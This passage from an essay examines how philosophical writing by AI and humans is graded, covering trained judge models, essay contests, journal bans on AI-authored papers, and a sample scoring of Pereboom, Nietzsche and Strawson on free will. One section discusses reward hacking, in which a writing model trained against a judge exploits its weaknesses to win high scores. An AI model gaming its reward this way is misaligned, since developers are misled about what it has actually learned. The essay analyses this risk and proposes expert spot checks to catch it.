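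To test whether style explained the gains, the team had the judges rate rewritten versions of the critiques. The trained judge still outperformed the original Qwen, so it can't simply have memorized the wording of its training examples. But a rewrite can change every sentence of a critique and still keep its length, confident tone and order of points. Even before training, Qwen rated the rewrites almost the same as the originals, so whatever misled it about weak critiques was mostly still there after the rewording.

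Translation into Mandarin is a harsher test, since it removes the English phrasing altogether. The results were mixed, and on two of the five test sets the trained judge did worse than the original. The team suspected that it had stopped training too soon, and retrained on one division of the data for twelve passes instead of three:

| Ranking error on one test set | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
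|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

With longer training, the gain in Mandarin was nearly as large as in English, even though this version had fewer critiques to learn from. That is the best evidence that the judge learned something about content, although it comes from a single split of the data. A translation keeps the same structure and the same objections in the same order, so the team rightly says that its tests don't prove the judge follows the reasoning.

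Two further tests would be more informative. The first breaks a single step in a strong critique without changing the prose style, for example by making it attack a claim the position never makes. A judge that follows the argument should lower its rating sharply. The second compares the judge's ratings of good model-written critiques with the experts' ratings, which would show whether the judge has started to penalize the style itself.

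### Judges as training rewards

The team sees its judge as a step towards a reward model. The judge would score another model's critiques, and training would lead that model to write more of the kinds that scored well. Snoswell and colleagues hope for something similar in ethics, where a model trained to recognize good moral reasoning could help train others to produce it.

The judge's developers expect a major challenge from reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the work the scores are supposed to measure. They think there are probably many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and that a writing model could learn these instead of learning to reason better.

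A judge can be good enough for testing and still fail as a training reward, because a test uses a fixed set of texts, while a writing model keeps trying new ones during training. The trained judge gave top marks to none of 100 worthless critiques. Even if those were a random sample, the judge could plausibly give top marks to as many as 3% of worthless critiques. If the rate were 1%, a writing model that produced 10,000 worthless critiques during training would get top marks for about 100 of them, and training would push it to write more like those.

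What a model learned from training against a judge would depend on the judge. A judge like Opus in the Counterexample Game would reward contrived cases that most philosophers would reject, and a checklist judge would reward mentioning everything. This is a prediction, since none of these studies trained a writer against its judge. But models already score at least 0.14 higher on Kierans and colleagues' test when told how many premises to list.

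Developers could catch some of this by having experts rate fresh samples of the writer's work during training, without seeing the judge's scores, and stopping training if the experts' ratings diverge from the judge's. At LMCA's pace of 5 to 15 minutes per critique, one expert would need about 8 to 25 hours to rate 100 critiques.

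## Grading whole essays: contests, journals and automated review

A critique rated for LMCA responds to a position that another writer has already chosen. Someone writing a full paper has to choose the question, decide how much space to give each objection, and make the reader care about the answer. Contest judges and journal referees grade this work along with the argument, mostly without a rubric.

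### What contest judges reward

One contest did publish its criteria. In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, offered $25,000 for essays on how AI might automate wisdom and philosophy. Entrants could use AI if they disclosed it, but only one of the 90 entries was obviously the work of a language model, so the contest mostly shows how people grade conceptual essays by other people. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, gave the judges four questions, which come to roughly this:

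1. Is the part of the topic that the essay tackles important?
2. Does the essay contain good analysis or valuable new ideas?
3. Is it clear and succinct, with a suitable degree of confidence?
4. Would the judges be excited to see others build on it?

Only one of the argument-analysis standard's four demands, clarity, appears by name in the contest's questions. "Good analysis" presumably covers the rest, but the "or" in the second question means that an essay with valuable new ideas doesn't need good analysis. The first and last questions are about importance and promise. LMCA raters don't score either, so even a critique of a trivial position can have a centrality of 1. The contest was also flexible about form. Cotton-Barratt would have accepted a business plan for an imaginary firm, whereas Pryor won't let his students write dialogues.

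The judges' comments on the winners are more informative than the questions. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes their criticism as well as their praise. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000, the second-largest prize, for an essay that proposed definitions of philosophy and wisdom. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, wrote that many of its thoughts felt "merely stated instead of argued for", and that Ruthenis confidently drew conclusions that didn't follow from what came before. Ruthenis defined philosophy as the work of deriving new ontologies, roughly new ways to divide reality into domains that people can study separately. Another judge, the Michigan philosopher David Manley, objected that theoretical physicists do this too, for example when they ask whether strings are a fundamental part of the world.

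This essay had unsupported premises, bad inferences and a central definition that failed on a real case, all of which are faults by the argument-analysis standard. It still beat nearly all the other essays. Nguyen thought it deserved a top prize because its ideas were ambitious and would matter a great deal if something close to them were true. She distinguished texts that give readers a lot to think about from texts rigorous enough for readers to trust the conclusion, and she put this essay firmly in the first group.

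Nguyen was also one of the LMCA raters. Insight adds little to a score under that rubric, but as a contest judge she let it outweigh serious faults of argument. Her two roles are consistent, since a critique has the narrower job of refuting something. Still, they show that a careful reader can value a good deal in an essay even if she could record almost none of it under the LMCA rubric.

Rigorous essays also did well. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for arguing that much of wisdom consists of answers that people or cultures have stored from past experience, rather than of working things out on the spot. Nguyen liked that whenever an objection occurred to her, Laine dealt with it or at least admitted it a few paragraphs later, but she thought the essay lacked a big original idea and that its parts were poorly connected. Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, was persuaded that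 Laine's distinction explains a lot about how wisdom differs from intelligence. Manley was not persuaded. He argued that a person who copies an inherited way to make arrows because generations of trial and error went into it is acting wisely, while a person who copies it out of superstition isn't. Both people rely on stored answers, so something else must separate wise from unwise. This objection challenges the core of Laine's original claim, but Laine still won first place.

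Chris Leong's essays on how to train wise AI won $4,000. Nguyen valued their overview of the options, although she wasn't convinced by their main recommendation. She also remarked that bullet points often hide gaps in an argument, and that she notices these gaps when she writes the points out. This is a useful warning to graders who treat a numbered layout as a sign of explicit reasoning.

These comments cover only the 14 winners, and the judges wrote them knowing the result. They show that an essay with a faulty argument could still win a prize, but not how many of the other 76 essays lost because their arguments were faulty.

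### A contest for essays by AI

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organized the AI Philosophy Competition to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced each one. Results are due at the end of January 2027. The essay prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. The announcement doesn't include criteria for a good essay, so the judges have to supply their own.

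The organizers named twelve judges and promised more. Several work largely on language, including Matthew Mandelkern, Rachel Sterken and Herman Cappelen. Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran are known for formal epistemology, which uses probability theory and logic to study rational belief. Daniel Greco works on epistemology, and John Hawthorne and Cian Dorr write on metaphysics and language. Hilary Greaves, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney work on ethics, often with tools from economics and decision theory. David Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness. None of the twelve is mainly a historian of philosophy or a philosopher of art.

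Brian Leiter, a philosopher who runs a widely read blog, called the judges good but noticed a skew towards fairly technical fields, where he thought one might expect language models to do better. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) he imagined two outcomes: the judges might find the essays poor, or they might find AI-assisted formal epistemology as good as the human kind, in which case departments could stop hiring formal epistemologists. (He apologized to his friends in the field.)

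A judge's field is weak evidence about their taste, since a formal epistemologist may care as much about depth as a historian does. But it does affect which essays they can check closely. If a paper about probability wins, that may be because models write better papers on probability than on other topics, or because this panel could verify its proofs and had to take more on trust in other papers. Comparing the topics of all the entries with those of the finalists would help to separate the two explanations.

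The design also limits what the results can show. The judges know that AI wrote most of every essay, and the announcement mentions no human essays mixed in for comparison. One essay will probably come first even if none is very good, so the judges' remarks will matter more than the ranking. Entrants could generate a hundred drafts and submit the best three. A prize would then show what a model can produce with a person choosing among its attempts, so the reports on method should include how much choosing the entrant did.

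An AI agent called Clips, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, complained about a related rule. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email in which Clips explained that it had finished an essay of about 2,300 words but had no human "custodian" to submit it. The contest's organizers require a custodian for correspondence and prize money, and say that this person need not count as the philosophical author. In its messages, Clips claimed that the contest can therefore only reveal what an AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, wasn't sure this raised a principled objection. A reasonable related objection is that the custodian's choice of which essay to send strongly affects what the judges see, even though the custodian's name doesn't affect the essay's quality.

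### Standards that shift

A panel with unwritten criteria may also change them over time. Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, asking them to assess anonymized philosophical responses and interviewing them about AI. According to Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, the participants came to recognize AI's "formal competence" as they grew more familiar with it, while narrowing what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

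This may have been moving the goalposts, but people sometimes discover what they value in a thing only when they meet something that lacks it. A teacher who has only seen tidy essays by students who understood the topic may well take tidiness as a sign of understanding, and has good reason to stop once a machine can produce tidy essays on demand. Sixteen people are too few to tell which explanation is more common. Graders could guard against moving the goalposts by writing down beforehand what would impress them. If an AI essay then met the description but did not impress them, they would at least have to say what the description had missed.

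### Where whole AI papers fail

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, lists faults that would hardly show in a one-paragraph critique. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, complains that a computer science paper he had recently reviewed, clearly written by AI, contained endless chains of semicolons and dashes, inflated negligible details and left important information in one of many appendices. He adds that models tend to dwell on minor technical points and struggle to produce truly innovative insights.

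Proportion is a property of a whole text. LMCA's dead weight rating penalizes sentences that contribute nothing to the argument, but every sentence in a badly proportioned paper may contribute something. A checklist also misses the problem, since a grader can tick an item whether the writer gave it a paragraph or a subordinate clause. The University of Washington's marking scheme wouldn't take many points off for bad proportion, though a referee would notice it within a few pages.

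Strohmaier is still optimistic. He thinks the prose matters little if philosophers use models to search rather than to write finished papers. Philosophical questions depend on one another across fields, as when a problem in metaphysics depends on semantics or physics, and AI agents can trace these links through far more literature than a person can read. They can also formalize published theories and look for counterexamples at scale. He expects the best results in decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where people can verify the output. Leiter had the same areas in mind.

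In most other areas, someone still has to decide whether each counterexample succeeds, and in Drucker and Mahowald's study a model judged far more leniently than people did. Without a better judge, a philosopher with ten thousand machine-made counterexamples would face several hundred hours of reading, as the LMCA team did. Strohmaier may be right that models will drive this kind of research, but his argument is strongest where counterexamples are easy to check.

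### A paper by Claude in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which printed Singer's famine paper in 1972, published an AI-written paper that Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong had worked on with Claude. The journal knew about Claude's part in it, and Goldstein included a report on the process, according to Svensson (2026), *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, a Swedish opinion piece on whether philosophers should use AI more.

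Svensson describes the article as wholly written by Claude, but Goldstein gives the model less credit. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

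How much credit Claude deserves for the paper's quality depends on which criteria we apply. Harrell's classroom rubric gives few points for the thesis, so a writer who was given one would lose very little. AI Impacts' judges asked first whether the topic was important and last whether anyone should build on the essay, and both answers depend heavily on the choice of thesis. Strohmaier complained that models dwell on minor points, a weakness that Goldstein's choice of thesis and topic would hide. So the acceptance shows that Claude, under close supervision, could write most of a paper good enough for a leading journal in ethics and political philosophy, but not that it could have found the paper's idea.

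Goldstein and the editor in chief, Jason Brennan, described the publication as an experiment. Goldstein's post about it on Daily Nous drew more than 340 comments, some furious and some delighted. The journal then barred further AI-authored content.

The stated reason for the ban concerns the purpose of journals, not the quality of the article. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the new policy assigns academic journals at least two functions, to spread new knowledge and to identify talented researchers. People have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to give researchers credentials. The policy describes talent as the ability to make and communicate new work, alone or with other researchers.

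This argument is about test validity. Hiring committees treat a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* as a measure of the ability of the person named on it, which works only if that person did the hard parts. If Claude did them, the referees can judge the paper correctly and the committee can still badly misjudge the candidate. The editors could therefore consider an AI paper excellent and reject it without contradicting themselves, so from now on the absence of AI-authored papers in the journal will not be evidence that AI writes bad philosophy.

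The journal *Ethics* has a similar rule for a different reason. It won't consider submissions that an AI wrote or co-wrote, because AI tools cannot take responsibility for them, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. The rule isn't a judgment about quality either, but it implies that a paper is partly a commitment by someone who can be held responsible for its claims.

### What a paper is for

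If a model wrote, without help, a paper with an important thesis, a valid argument, true premises and beautiful prose, should a journal publish it?

Someone who thinks philosophers do research to collect important truths should accept philosophy written by AI, because the truth of a conclusion doesn't depend on who found it. The argument-analysis standard fits this view, since its four demands apply only to the text. Kaufman (2026), a philosopher writing on Leiter's blog, rejects this view of research, which he finds common among colleagues who defend the use of AI. Seth Lazar rejects it too. *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg 2026) carries his announcement of an annual conference and volume whose editors think philosophical progress involves more than accumulating true claims. Lazar thinks meeting in person matters even more when AI systems can produce a superficially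 plausible paper in one attempt.

Lazar has also done much to develop ways of grading models. He co-wrote the critique of MoReBench and the proposal to compare models' moral justifications with experts' step by step. As an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, he also publicly shared the journal's new policy. These positions are compatible if grading a text is separate from deciding whether to publish it. Experts can score a model's argument to learn what the model can do, and philosophers can still reserve their journals and conferences for conversations among themselves.

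Defenders of AI papers can fairly reply that if a model proved some widely accepted argument for eating meat unsound, people would want to know. A community that ignored the proof because of its source would be putting conversation ahead of correcting its mistakes. The *Philosophy & Public Affairs* policy partly concedes this by pointing to other places where people can share knowledge. That answer works only if philosophers read what appears there, and most of them use journals to decide what to read.

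### Authorship as evidence

*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) sets out an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel that doesn't depend on any special view of what philosophy is for. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, writes that readers could judge a philosophical view entirely on its face in a simple world, but in the actual world it helps to have evidence about the quality of the evidence. The fact that an expert human wrote a text is evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about, even if a model would have produced the same words.

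Some invented numbers make that last step plausible. Suppose 20% of unsolicited papers by expert humans deserve careful reading, and 2% of those by models do. A reader who skims a paper gets a favorable impression from 90% of the deserving ones and 30% of the rest. After a favorable skim, the human paper has a 43% chance of deserving a careful read (0.18 out of 0.42). The model's paper has about a 6% chance (0.018 out of 0.312), even if the two papers are word-for-word identical.

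The example also shows that the argument would fail if models' papers deserved attention as often as experts' papers did, because the two chances would then be equal. Schwitzgebel's reason could therefore weaken with each generation of models. It also weakens as the reader studies the texts more closely, and a reader who studied both thoroughly and never made mistakes would learn nothing more from the byline. The argument is therefore strong advice for someone with more papers than they can read, but weaker advice for a contest judge, who has already agreed to read the entries.

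Philosophers read difficult texts with charity partly because they trust the author. A referee may spend an hour looking for the sense in an obscure paragraph by a respected colleague, but only a minute on the same paragraph from a model. Human and AI philosophy can be hard to tell apart. Schwitzgebel helped to train a model on the writings of Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett had trouble distinguishing its answers from his. Blind grading would give both paragraphs the same attention, but in a contest where AI wrote every entry, the judges would know that they were reading a model's work.

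### Referees, human and otherwise

Schwitzgebel points out that when an article appears in *Noûs* or *Ethics*, readers know that several human experts judged it worthy after rigorous review. AI assistance is eroding this information. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He warns that the figure varies with the detection software and with how many false alarms one tolerates. Even if 12% is only roughly right, readers can be less sure than they used to be that the person named on a paper wrote its sentences.

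Some referees now use AI as well. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions both AI-written referee reports and journals swamped by AI-generated submissions. Automated review will tempt overloaded editors, as it tempts developers, because no other kind keeps pace with the writing. Undisclosed use is worse than official use, because an editor who receives a model's report under a colleague's name will give it the weight of a colleague's judgment. An editor who chose a model as a screening tool could first test it on papers the journal had already judged and allow for its known bias toward fluent prose.

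Noichl's figure doesn't show whether the AI-assisted papers were any good. Referees let them through, but "assistance" may cover anything from a polished paragraph to most of an article, and many of the human papers referees see are no better. A journal could find out more by sampling its accepted papers, some with signs of AI text and some without, and asking new referees to grade them without knowing which were which. Those referees would have to write their reports themselves, not with AI.

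## What the criteria mark down: three responses to one position

A grader can find out what a rubric leaves out by scoring widely admired philosophy strictly by its rules and looking at where the work loses marks. A low score doesn't prove that the rubric is bad, because famous work has faults too. But each lost mark comes from a particular rule, so the grader can ask whether the work has a real fault there or a merit that the rule gives no credit for.

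The LMCA rubric suits this exercise because its rules are precise. Suppose the position we criticize is "People have free will, so wrongdoers deserve punishment." The writings of Derk Pereboom, Friedrich Nietzsche and P. F. Strawson all bear on this claim, in very different ways.

### Three philosophers on free will and punishment

Pereboom comes closest to the argument-analysis standard. He argues against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he imagines Professor Plum, who is thinking about killing White. Just before Plum starts to reason, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill. If they hadn't pressed it, he would have refrained. Plum still meets the conditions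 that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He approves of the desire he acts on, selfish reasoning is in character for him, the desire isn't irresistible, and he would have decided differently if he had had certain other reasons. Pereboom's intuition is that Plum is still not responsible.

He then removes the manipulation in stages. In the second version, neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life instead of using the button. In the third, an intensive upbringing shapes him, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that none of these changes affects Plum's responsibility, because factors beyond his control determine his decision in every version. So if Plum isn't responsible in the first version, nobody in a deterministic world is. Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for knowingly doing wrong, whether or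 not the blame does any good.

Much of the skill is in repairing the example. Some critics suspect that the button must give Plum an irresistible urge. Pereboom answers by measuring selfishness in invented units. The neuroscientists give Plum 15 units, which is just enough, and he would have needed 16 if he had recently heard about a good pay rise. Another critic, Eddy Nahmias, thinks readers assume that the neuroscientists would increase the dose if Plum were kinder, so Pereboom stipulates that their machine can't go above 15.

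The passage by Nietzsche is section 7 of "The Four Great Errors", a chapter of *Twilight of the Idols*. He claims that "the doctrine of the will was essentially invented for purposes of punishment". In his account, ancient priests wanted a right to punish, for themselves or for God, and only people who had acted freely could be guilty, so the priests taught that every action came from a conscious choice. He ends by calling Christianity "a metaphysics of the hangman".

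In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) describes a dispute between optimists and pessimists about determinism. Optimists think that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behavior in useful ways. Pessimists reply that being useful doesn't make blame or punishment deserved, and that real desert requires determinism to be false. Strawson thinks both sides have overlooked some ordinary facts about people. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are among what Strawson calls reactive attitudes, our reactions to the good or ill will that other people show. Moral indignation is the same kind of reaction on someone else's behalf.

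We set the reactive attitudes aside for two kinds of reason. Pleas such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" show that the injury did not express ill will. Pleas such as "he's only a child" lead us to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson argues that determinism would not make either kind of plea true of everybody. It doesn't imply that nobody ever means any harm, and not everyone can be abnormal. He also thinks people could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether. If they could, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. The general framework of attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits" a rational justification from outside.

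### Scoring them by the rules

The scores below are the author's illustration, not LMCA ratings. Each range shows roughly how far apart two careful raters could score a response while both following the rubric.

| Rating | Pereboom's argument | Nietzsche's section 7 | Strawson's lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.2–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Strength | 0.3–0.8 | 0–0.1 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.06–0.8 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.6 |
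| Correctness | 0.7–1 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Clarity | 1 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Dead weight (high is bad) | 0 | 0.1–0.3 | 0–0.1 |
| Single issue (not a measure of quality) | 1 | 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Overall | 0.1–0.8 | 0–0.2 | 0–0.6 |

Pereboom's range is surprisingly wide, mostly because "free will" has more than one plausible sense, and raters should mainly use the one least favorable to the critique. If Pereboom is right, a compatibilist who wrote the position would have a serious problem. A libertarian (in this debate, someone who thinks people have free will because determinism is false) would not, because she already agrees that nobody in a deterministic world deserves punishment. The argument about Plum attacks a claim she never made, so its centrality against her is close to 0. Pereboom argues against libertarians in his books, but a rater who has only the argument about Plum can't give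 him credit for that.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the rater shares the intuition about Plum. Some philosophers hold Plum responsible in the first case. Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that he can't call compatibilists irrational if their intuitions differ from his. The same difficulty divided the LMCA raters over the person born without legs. Under the rubric, raters score the correctness of such claims by combining their own sense of what is intuitive with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive. That is reasonable, but two raters who guess differently will still give different scores.

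Nietzsche does badly on any reading. Raters are told to read literally, and the position makes no claim about where the idea of free will came from, so a critique of its origins has a centrality of 0. Another rater might take Nietzsche to be attacking the belief itself, which would raise the centrality to 1, but the strength would then be close to 0 because a priest's motives for teaching something don't show that it is false. His historical claim is also hard to check, and the rubric lets raters fall back on their uninformed credence for such claims. The phrase "a metaphysics of the hangman" probably lowers his score somewhat, since remarks that are purely about tone count as dead weight. A rater who found the passage brilliant could add about a tenth for insight.

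Strawson may agree with the position. If "free will" only means that wrongdoers often know what they are doing and aren't forced to do it, he agrees that people have it, and he keeps a place for desert. His lecture would then attack no part of the position, and its centrality would be 0. If "free will" means a freedom that requires determinism to be false, he attacks the inference from free will to desert, because he thinks desert doesn't rest on any such freedom. Some raters will also find his argument evasive. He says it is "useless to ask" whether it would be rational to do what we can't do. But people's inability to stop resenting wrongdoers doesn't show that the wrongdoers deserve it, just as our inability to stop seeing an optical illusion doesn't show that the illusion is accurate.

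Strawson also loses marks for clarity, because his meaning is hard to determine. He warns that his language will be "unscientific and imprecise", since he is mostly describing commonplaces, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant more than sixty years later. McGeer (2014) finds three mutually supporting lines of defense in the lecture, based on human nature, everyday practice and consequences. Calling Strawson a consequentialist is a bold reading, since he complains that optimists look only at social utility.

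So a rater could give 0 to a lecture that De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, describe as one of the most influential papers of twentieth-century analytic philosophy. Its influence doesn't show that it is good, and Strawson's vagueness may even have helped, because it left later philosophers more to argue about. But he also made a definite, general claim, that we excuse people for only two kinds of reason, and Plum looks like a counterexample to it. Plum knows what he is doing, nobody pushes him, and he isn't a child or deluded, yet many readers excuse him. As a critique of Strawson, Pereboom's argument would have a centrality close to 1.

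Most of the spread in these scores comes from different readings of the position's eight words, so the example may seem unfair to the rubric. The LMCA team tries to avoid very unclear positions, and a longer one that defined "free will" would narrow the score ranges for Pereboom and Strawson. It would not narrow Nietzsche's much. It would also require someone to decide in advance which question about free will the critics should answer, and Strawson's main contribution was to change the question.

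### Nietzsche as a debunking argument

A defender of the argument-analysis standard can reply that Nietzsche scored badly only because nobody had reconstructed him. His passage looks like a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it were true:

1. People believe in free will because priests who wanted to punish them spread the belief.
2. (Unstated.) The priests would have spread it whether or not people had free will.
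3. (Unstated.) A belief that people would hold whether or not it were true is unjustified, unless they have independent evidence for it.
4. Nobody has independent evidence of free will.
5. Therefore, the belief in free will is unjustified.

Nietzsche argues for something like line 4 in section 3, though line 4 itself isn't in section 7. The best independent evidence of free will is probably our experience of deciding to do something and then doing it. Nietzsche thinks this experience misleads us. He writes that the will "no longer moves anything", and that it accompanies some events and is missing from others. He concludes that there are no mental causes at all, which goes much further than line 4 requires and is much harder to believe.

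Line 2 is also doubtful. People who want to punish have some reason to find out who did wrong on purpose, since punishing accidents does little to prevent them. The wish to punish could therefore have made people better at noticing a real difference between deliberate and accidental harm. Then the belief that people sometimes choose what they do might both come from punishment and be true. Reconstructing the argument helps here, because a reader carried along by Nietzsche's prose could easily miss this gap.

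The reconstruction scores better than the original, but its score is limited because even a perfect debunking argument shows only that we have no good reason to believe in free will, not that we lack it. A reader who was certain we have free will might drop to 50% confidence, which corresponds to a strength of 0.5. If a rater thinks the chance that all the premises are true is between 20% and 80%, the strength is between 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

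A rater could also score the whole chapter, which contains more direct arguments. In section 8 Nietzsche argues that nobody gives people their qualities, neither God, nor society, nor their parents, nor they themselves, so nobody is responsible for being the way they are. This is quite close to Pereboom's point about factors beyond a person's control. It needs the further premise that people are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for what they are, and compatibilists reject that premise. The author's illustrative scores for the three versions are:

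| Rating | Section 7 as written | Debunking reconstruction | Whole chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality × strength | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Correctness | 0.2–0.5 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Clarity | 0.6–0.9 | 1 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Overall | 0–0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.5 |

### Can any good philosophy be reconstructed?

The general reply is that any good philosophy can be reconstructed, so the standard doesn't disadvantage good philosophers. Singer didn't number his premises either, and his paper holds up very well when they are numbered. If someone says a passage contains an insight that nobody can state as a claim with reasons for it, it is fair to ask how they know it is an insight and not just an impressive sentence. Strawson can be reconstructed too, since his argument about the two kinds of excuse has clear premises and a clear conclusion. Numbering them would make it easier to see where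 the Plum case poses a problem for the argument.

But the reconstruction of Nietzsche drops several things, including the general theory that section 7 belongs to. In the sections just before it, he argues that people who feel bad want a reason for the feeling, prefer any explanation to none, and choose a familiar one. A banker thinks of business and a Christian thinks of sin. Free will is then one case of a common habit, and a reader who accepts the theory can look for others, while the numbered version covers only free will.

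It also changes what Nietzsche is trying to do. He says that he and his allies want to get guilt and punishment "back out of the world", which would change how people feel and behave, not only how confident they are of a proposition. Elsewhere in the book he writes that moral judgments can never be taken literally, but are valuable as symptoms of the people who make them. A rater who reads him literally, as the LMCA rubric asks, has already rejected his method before scoring him. The rater perhaps has good reason to reject it, but hasn't given an argument for doing so.

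A response can also examine what a belief does for the people who hold it. Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), argues that philosophers who study the history of our concepts may be asking what those concepts do rather than whether they are accurate, since ways of describing the world also help to shape it. On this reading, Nietzsche's passage could be valuable even if people do have free will. For example, a judge with excellent reasons to believe in free will might still begin to wonder, after reading Nietzsche, why she thinks about it mainly when she wants to send somebody to prison.

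A defender could reconstruct that as well:

1. People invoke free will mostly when they want to punish.
2. If people invoke an idea mostly when they want to punish, they should examine their motives for invoking it.
3. Therefore, people should examine their motives when they invoke free will.

The argument is valid, and both premises are plausible enough to discuss, so the defender is right that this part of Nietzsche fits the form. But it scores 0 as a critique of the position, because someone can accept the conclusion and go on believing that wrongdoers deserve punishment. It loses credit mostly because the criteria require a good response to refute something, and only a little because it was put into premises. Graders who want to give credit for this kind of work could keep the numbered premises and drop the requirement to refute.

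Reconstructing an argument also takes work, usually by someone other than the writer. Readers have had well over a century to find the best version of Nietzsche's arguments. A grader with a hundred essays by a language model will not spend hours looking for a debunking argument in a single paragraph insulting priests. An essay that needed such reconstruction would probably get the score in the left-hand column of the table.

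### Doubts within analytic philosophy

Strawson's scores are evidence that the standard can undervalue analytic philosophy too, and several analytic philosophers have argued that their tradition does much of its best work by means other than argument analysis.

Timothy Williamson, in *Model-Building in Philosophy* (2017), argues that philosophers often make progress as scientists do, by building simplified models and replacing them with better ones. For example, standard logics of knowledge describe people who know every logical consequence of everything they know. Nobody is like that, but pointing this out damages the model no more than pointing out that nobody's beliefs are exact probabilities damages a probabilistic model of belief. A critic does more damage by offering a model that explains the same things and more.

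The LMCA rubric protects philosophical models a little. The objection that nobody is logically perfect should score low, because it is "priced in". Raters also rate a critique as weaker if a minor, obvious change to the position would avoid it. But these rules only help a model that someone else is attacking. A philosopher who answers the claim about punishment by building a better model of blame, without showing that the claim is false, gets very little credit.

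Friedrich Waismann, in *How I See Philosophy* (1956), goes further and denies that philosophical arguments prove anything, though he thinks they can have force without being deductive. He compares the philosopher to a barrister, who brings out the weaknesses of one view, offers another way of looking at things, and leaves the reader to judge. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick makes fun of philosophers who want arguments powerful enough to force readers to agree. He prefers to explain how something is possible. For example, a philosopher might describe one way people could have free will if determinism were true, without proving that they do.

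These doubts are a problem for anyone who requires every argument to be deductively valid. LMCA raters don't, and they can give a strength of 0.5 to a barrister's case that leaves the reader half convinced. Pereboom already works more or less this way, since he hopes to sway undecided readers and doesn't claim to compel the rest. Nozick's explanations fare worse, because an account of how free will is possible refutes only someone who says it's impossible.

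### What goes under-rewarded

Each of these losses has a rule behind it, and in each case graders could do something about it:

| Contribution | Example | What costs it marks on LMCA | How graders could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new question | When and why do we set resentment aside? | Centrality depends on the position as written | Ask raters whether answering the new question would help with the old one |
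| A new concept | Strawson's objective attitude | The overall score starts from centrality × strength, and insight adds about 0.1 | Give raters fresh cases and see whether the concept helps to sort them |
| An interpretation of a text | McGeer's reading of Strawson | Raters read with minimal interpretation and reward refutation | Check the reading against passages it ought to explain |
| A systematic theory | Nietzsche's account of why people misidentify causes | Raters score it against one position at a time | Compare it with a rival theory on how much each explains, and how simply |
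| A diagnosis of why people hold a belief | Nietzsche on priests | Only arguments about the matter itself count towards strength | Pair it with a position about why people hold the belief |

The last of these is the easiest to fix. If the position were "People came to believe in free will because they noticed that they had it," Nietzsche's claim about the priests would have a centrality of 1, and raters could judge whether the history is right. Interpretation isn't hard to accommodate either, since Harrell gives students marks for accurate accounts of a text.

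Concepts are harder, and Pereboom's work shows why they matter. If nobody could have acted otherwise, it seems unfair to tell a man who couldn't control his abusive behavior that he ought not to have behaved that way. Pereboom agrees, and concludes that in such a world we couldn't properly use "ought" to demand something of a particular person at a particular time. But he thinks we could still use another kind of "ought", which recommends a better state of affairs, to tell the man not to behave this way in future. This distinction refutes the objection that free will skeptics can't say "ought" at all, but most of its value is in showing them how to talk to people. An LMCA rater who scored it as a critique would record little beyond the refutation.

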